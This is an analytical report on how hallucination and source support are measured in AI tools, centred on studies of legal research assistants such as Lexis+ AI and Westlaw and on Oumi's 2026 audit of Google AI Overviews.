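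Magesh and colleagues used "grounded" more strictly than computing researchers usually do, requiring the source to govern the question as well as support the answer. One of their questions was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit is a regional federal appeals court, and such courts aren't bound by each other's decisions.

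Suppose a tool retrieves an opinion in which a different circuit says employers must do so, and answers "Yes", citing that opinion. A faithfulness check passes the answer because the opinion supports it. Under the study's scheme, the answer is a hallucination whichever way the Sixth Circuit has ruled. It is incorrect if the Sixth Circuit has decided otherwise, and misgrounded if the Sixth Circuit agrees.

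The two definitions also differ for answers without citations. An uncited answer that the retrieved text supports passes a faithfulness check but counts as ungrounded under the study's definition.

### Applying an overruled case

For decades, US courts judged restrictions on abortion by the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply rational basis review, a much more lenient test.

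In a trial they excluded from their results, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI when the undue burden standard applies. The tool answered as if the standard were still in force. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that opinion's description of *Casey*.

Suppose a detector receives only a passage from *Reynolds* explaining that, under *Casey*, a state may not impose an undue burden on abortion before a fetus is viable. If the answer states the same rule, Ragas would count the claim as supported and RT4CHART would label it entailed. An LLM judge might remember *Dobbs* from its training, but a strict prompt would tell it not to use that knowledge. To reject the answer reliably, the check needs more information:

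| Information | Use in this example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the question | The answer would have been right before *Dobbs* | The log |
| Place the question concerns | *Dobbs* removed the federal standard, but a state constitution may have its own | The question, if the user mentions it |
| Court that decided each case | Every US court must follow the Supreme Court on the federal Constitution | The heading of each opinion |
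| Later treatment of the rule | *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* | A citator, a database of how later cases have treated earlier ones |

The check has to include *Casey*, the case that the rule came from, even though the answer cites *Reynolds*. Looking up *Reynolds* alone would not have been enough, because Lexis+ AI's list of sources showed it with a positive symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis' citator.

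Westlaw's citator shows a red flag if a case is no longer good law on at least one point, but the case may still be valid on the point that the answer uses, so an automatic filter that removed every flagged case would lose some good sources.

In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. Users saw the outdated rule without the citation that would have revealed the problem. Removing the outdated passage before the model writes the answer would be safer than removing the citation afterwards.

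*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also consider the forum and the stage of the proceedings. For example, Lexis+ AI wrongly cited a trial court's opinion for the standard that appeals courts use when they change an award of attorney's fees. The opinion gave the standard that trial courts use when they grant one.

Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about abortion for a different reason. It cited three articles that all discussed the reversal of *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Checking the answer against the full articles should have caught the error, though checking it against a short excerpt might not have.

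### Retrieval faults and reasoning faults

The tools showed users which documents they had retrieved, but not which passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents with the answers to identify likely causes of each hallucination. For each tool, the table gives the percentage of hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The columns can add up to more than 100% because some hallucinations had several causes.

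| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the best available sources. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, and Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which the tool had to identify before it could search for the right documents.

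Inapplicable authority is a source that comes from the wrong court or place, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer valid. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines.

In a reasoning error, the model misreads a source that may be suitable. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another answer, the tool reported that the Supreme Court had decided the opposite of what it actually decided.

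A faithfulness check can catch reasoning errors like these because the source contradicts the answer. It is much less useful against the other causes, since an answer can match an irrelevant or outdated source exactly. If a check removed every hallucination that involved a reasoning error and no others, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would fall from 17% to about 12%, and Westlaw's from 33% to about 13%. The two tools would then be nearly equal, but about one answer in eight would still be wrong or misgrounded.

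This estimate is rough. The researchers often couldn't isolate a single cause, and a check would also catch some claims that the model invented after a poor search. But it would miss some reasoning errors, especially if it received only part of an opinion. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. A passage from the opinion's account of the facts would support the tool's description, but the ruling that the law is invalid comes later in the opinion.

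Splitting an answer into claims could hide another of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean courts can't waive them. The idea seems to have come from a retrieved 1996 case. If the splitting model shortened the claim to "The deadlines are jurisdictional", that case would probably support it.

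Magesh and colleagues decided against automatic grading for two reasons. They found that language models couldn't reliably distinguish a court's binding decision from its passing remarks, though later models may do better. They also found that the reason for an error was often outside the cited document, for example in a later case that had replaced it.

### What "hallucination-free" promised

Before the study, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content and building in checks. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, claimed that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts.

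LexisNexis' promise was narrower than it may have sounded. Legal Dive quotes the company as explaining that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), LexisNexis said it promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that the answers would be perfect.

A link to a real document doesn't show that the document supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it named a real case that a different judge had decided. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also keep a promise to link only to real documents.

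Both companies disputed the results. LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters objected to the researchers' use of Ask Practical Law AI for research on cases and statutes, which was not its purpose, and said the right tool was AI-Assisted Research. The company had refused the researchers access to that tool three times. It granted access after they released their first results, and the tool then hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

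Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). On its blog, Legal Current, the company suggested that the study had included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and were not estimating the error rate for ordinary use. Both figures may therefore be accurate, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's questions and grading rules.

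The companies have since made their marketing claims more cautious. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of an old blog post. One lawyer had quoted the original post to a court to explain why they relied on the tool, and was later fined $3,500. By 2025, LexisNexis was advertising that Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination, partly by using case law reviewed by Shepard's. Thomson Reuters now makes a similar claim about CoCounsel.

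### Newer tests

The 2024 rates don't describe current products. LexisNexis released its assistant Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX considers the study's results outdated and today's tools much better. Newer evaluations partly support this view, but they measure different things.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers, who were not allowed to use generative AI, scored 69%.

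The grading included a separate score for authority, which required sources to exist and still be good law. A superseded law or a case from a court with no binding force could earn at most two of three points. The legal tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on authority, although their accuracy was about the same. Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

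The test was easier than real research in one important way, because the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the test also left out the two market leaders. Vals AI allowed companies to withdraw before publication, and it has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools from the two market leaders on surveys of state law. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

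The two tools made opposite errors. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. It wrongly reported that Alaska could recover food benefits, and pointed to unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions may have put its tool at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to cut the background information.

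STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83%. It adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section of a law before a model reads it, so the model is less likely to misread the section for lack of context.

The answer key was incomplete, even though government lawyers had spent over six months compiling it. It listed ten states with self-employment programmes for unemployed people, and STARA found five more. After the researchers corrected omissions like these, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They corrected the key only where it disagreed with STARA, so this figure isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, which might also have risen.

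*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research, using the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its answers about the regulation and 8.3% of those about the civil code. The worst did so in nearly half. The 8.3% may be too low, because a narrower measure that counts only contradicted claims gives a higher figure, 16.6%, for the same answers.

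These results provide little evidence about outdated or inapplicable sources, because each collection covered a single body of law and only three of the 317 questions depended on place or date.

Errors from current tools still reach the courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that Westlaw's and LexisNexis' AI tools often cite cases that don't stand for the stated principle.

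*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count covers both general chatbots and legal tools. It can't be used to calculate an error rate for either, because it leaves out correct filings and errors that nobody noticed.

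## The 2026 audit of AI Overviews: correct answers their sources do not support

Google's AI Overviews became notorious in 2024 for repeating false claims from their sources. An audit in early 2026 found that they far more often answered the question correctly but included claims that their cited sources didn't support.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the audit for The New York Times. The audit checked whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. Checking both is rarely possible because measuring correctness requires known correct answers.

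### How Oumi judged the overviews

The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, explains that each had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure:

1. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times.
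2. Another model converted the screenshot to text, and the program downloaded the cited pages.
3. Many of Google's citations link to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept an overview only if all its citations were of this kind and the program could find every passage.
4. GPT-5 compared the overview with the gold answer and judged whether it answered the question correctly.
5. HallOumi++, Oumi's own detector, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

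Oumi did this in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

### Correct and supported

The share of correct overviews rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. It reports that both rounds covered 4,326 searches, but Webb's detailed results for February cover only 1,609 overviews.

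| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Every claim supported** | 630 (39%) | Not published |
| **At least one unsupported claim** | 842 (52%) | Not published |
| **Total** | 1,472 (91%) | 137 (9%) |

An operator without gold answers who flagged every overview that contained an unsupported claim would have flagged 979 overviews. Only 137 overviews were incorrect, so at least 842 of the flagged ones (86%) would have answered the question correctly.

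The detector could also have missed many of the wrong answers, because support was only a weak sign that an overview was right. The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each. The cited passages supported 67% of the claims overall, 68% of those in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones.

In one of the Times' examples of wrong answers, an overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post without the date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A checker that found 1987 on the Wikipedia page could have accepted the answer.

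Another overview claimed there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a third, which misread a tourism website and named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. A checker given the relevant parts of these pages should flag both answers.

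### The change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

The Times reported that 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked websites didn't completely support them. Webb's diagram shows that these are percentages of all overviews, including incorrect ones. Both figures come from only the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect overviews and citations in both rounds.

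| The same 158 questions | October (Gemini 2) | February (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Unsupported share of correct answers | 42% | 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it. With 158 questions, the increase from 37% to 56% is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The improvement in correctness on these questions, from 89% to 94%, is small enough that it could be chance. Google can also generate a different overview when someone repeats a search seconds later, so some answers would have changed even without a new model.

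Webb suggests that newer models that reason before answering may hallucinate more. Longer overviews could have the same effect, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. Google may also have changed how it selects the passages to cite. The audit can't separate these explanations, and Webb gives the number of claims only for February.

### Different standards for correctness and support

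GPT-5 checked only whether the overview answered the question, while HallOumi++ checked every claim. An overview could therefore count as correct even if it contained a false statement. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one that gave the correct age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date.

The 842 overviews in the "correct" column with an unsupported claim may include three kinds of problem. In this invented example, the question is when the Bob Marley Museum opened:

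| Overview | Cited passage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1986." | Describes the museum but gives no year | The answer itself has no support |
| "It opened in 1986 in Kingston." | Gives only the year | A true addition has no support |
| "It opened in 1986, on the tenth anniversary of Marley's death." | Gives only the year | A false addition has no support |

The museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death. All three overviews would count as correct with an unsupported claim, but only the third would mislead the reader. Webb doesn't report how many of the 842 were of each kind, so the audit doesn't show that half of the overviews gave an unsupported answer to the question.

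### Google's objections to the questions

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. *SimpleQA Verified*, an earlier paper by Google researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), had found incorrect gold answers, a narrow range of topics and many near-duplicates in the benchmark, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000.

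Most of the questions they removed were duplicates, came from publishers that restrict AI use, or upset the balance of topics. But when they checked 1,218 remaining questions for conflicting sources, they removed 145 (12%). The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, because they had deliberately kept questions where leading models' answers were marked wrong, and some of those answers may have been right.

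Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the original and cleaned versions are within about 3% of each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the scores are similar partly because the researchers made the cleaned version harder. Haas and colleagues report that correcting or removing doubtful answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original version.

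Wrong gold answers also matter more when a system is usually right. If 3% of SimpleQA's gold answers were wrong, a system that always gave the true answer would still be marked wrong 3% of the time, a third of the error rate Oumi measured. But wrong gold answers can't explain the missing support, because HallOumi++ didn't use the gold answers.

The second objection is also partly justified. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its models had answered wrongly, and designed the benchmark for models without web access. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's complaint about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but said outside evaluations were crucial to avoid conflicts of interest.

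The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of errors in ordinary searches. The Times multiplied a similar rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but many searches produce no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending US searches. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour, without correcting for the unusually difficult questions.

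Google has also released newer models since the audit, including Gemini 3.5 in May 2026.

### A model judging a model

Google also objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another". Webb replies that researchers, including those at Google, commonly use LLM judges, and that people at Oumi checked a sample of the verdicts. On 25 accurate overviews, they found that the detector produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

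At three claims per overview, this sample contained only about 75 claims. It came from accurate overviews, so it provides no evidence about the detector's errors on inaccurate ones. The checkers also saw the detector's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

The detector's accuracy makes a large difference to the result. Oumi (2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 74.8% for an earlier version, HallOumi, on the company's own benchmark. Suppose a detector catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 25% of supported ones. If it flags 33% of all claims, as in the audit, the true unsupported share is

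(0.33 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.16

The hand check suggests HallOumi++ is much better than this. But Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the audit, so outsiders could not test it on the same overviews.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be about inference. Oumi designed HallOumi not to make assumptions when judging support, so it may reject a claim that a reader would accept as obvious from the passage. HallOumi++ has separate labels for inferences, embellishments, common knowledge and lies. Webb combines these labels instead of reporting a count for each, so the results don't show how serious the unsupported claims were.

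Oumi had a commercial reason to publicise a high rate of unsupported claims. Webb's article promotes its platform for building similar detectors and offers new users free credits. Google has an interest in a low rate and, according to a data scientist quoted by Ortiz, has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures for AI Overviews. A third party's replication using an openly available detector would be more persuasive than either company's assurances.

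### Cited passages and the text the model received

Even with a perfect detector, Oumi could not have determined whether the overviews were faithful to the retrieved context, because it had only the passages that Google displayed as citations. Webb acknowledges that Google may have given Gemini other parts of the cited pages, or sources that the overview didn't cite.

Google's own descriptions make this likely. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews may run several searches for one question, and Google's models identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the model works with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. A claim that appears unsupported could therefore come from:

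- another part of a cited page
- a page that the model read but the overview didn't cite
- the Knowledge Graph or another Google database
- model memory.

Conversely, a page that Google found after the model had written a claim may support that claim without having influenced it.

Other search assistants also leave out sources. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers by models with web search in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*. A typical answer from Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar left about three relevant pages uncited, and the logs for 34% of Gemini's answers recorded no page visits. These answers came through a programming interface, not from AI Overviews, but they show that citations can be a poor guide to what a model read. The researchers suspected that some logs were incomplete, especially OpenAI's, which seemed to list mainly the pages that the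 answer cited.

Xu and colleagues compared each overview with the full cited pages, which removes one source of doubt. They did this for trending US searches in March and April 2026, using a Grok model as the judge.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches |
| Text used as the reference | Cited passages | Full cited pages |
| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
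| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with no unsupported claim | 39% to 48% | 42% |

Oumi's figure is a range because the number of incorrect overviews with full support is unknown. The two studies' shares of unsupported claims differed by a factor of three, but their shares of fully supported overviews were similar because Xu and colleagues split each overview into many more claims. The studies also used different questions and judges, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from using full pages.

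Xu and colleagues still couldn't see everything the model had received. Only 48% of claims about climate and weather matched the cited pages, mainly because Google takes current temperatures and forecasts from data feeds. The figures on a weather page had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. They also left out social media pages. If those pages had supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate of unsupported claims would have fallen from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

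A user who wants to verify an overview can open the cited links but can't inspect Google's internal data. The audit is therefore better evidence about whether users can check an overview than about whether Gemini followed its sources.

### GPT-5.5 at LongEval

The 2026 LongEval task, a scientific question-answering competition, avoided this limitation by giving every system ten known documents for each question. Some of the documents were irrelevant, and the systems were asked to cite sources in their answers. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, compared four of their own systems on 47 questions. The organisers scored the answers against hidden gold answers, and the researchers measured support separately with Ragas, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

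The audit measured support in two ways. Global faithfulness is the share of claims that at least one of the ten documents supports, while citation faithfulness counts only the documents the answer cites.

| System | Word overlap with gold answer | Global faithfulness | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 with ordinary retrieval | 0.132 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
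| Gemma 4 with filtered passages and citations | 0.126 | 0.784 | 0.758 |

GPT-5.5 came first on the organisers' two measures of similarity to the gold answer. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on two other measures, citing only relevant documents and covering the most key points. Both scored well below the Gemma systems for faithfulness.

GPT-5.5's two faithfulness scores show that an auditor who reads only the cited documents can miss support for a claim. On average, the cited documents failed to support 58% of its claims, but all ten documents together failed to support only 44%. About a quarter of the claims that appeared unsupported therefore had support in a document that GPT-5.5 received but did not cite.

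Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two larger models answered mainly from memory. Their scores don't establish this, because a support check can't show where a claim came from. They also used only one judge, without calibrating it against people, and it may have missed support in the ten full documents. Filtering passages and citations did not improve citation faithfulness over ordinary retrieval by a statistically significant amount.

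Their filtered system sometimes declined to answer when the passages lacked the information. These refusals lowered its similarity to the gold answers, so a developer who used only the official scores would have had a reason to remove a useful safeguard.

### Whether a true but unsupported claim is a fault

A correct answer that its sources do not support fails Google's own standard of showing only information that web results support. Without a supporting page, readers have to take Google's word that the answer is true. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked in the Times article.

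The argument against treating a correct but unsupported answer as a serious error is that the reader still receives correct information. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Hallucination*, a description of an evaluation metric, calls such claims "self-knowledge" and treats them as potentially acceptable. The metric counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is both incorrect and unsupported by the retrieved text. In one example, a model gives ABB's return on equity as 21.4%, while the retrieved documents give 28.6%.

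This distinction is useful, but the metric needs a gold answer that covers every claim. SimpleQA's gold answers are too short for this. A gold answer of "1986" supports neither the true addition "in Kingston" nor the false one about the tenth anniversary, so the metric would reject both.

Someone would have to check the additions against other sources. By doing this for a random 100 of the 842 correct overviews with unsupported claims, Oumi could have estimated the share containing a false statement to within about ten percentage points.

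The two kinds of addition need different fixes. Google should remove or correct a false date of death, but it only needs to find and cite a page that confirms a true one. If Google deleted every unsupported claim, its support score would rise, but users would lose correct information.
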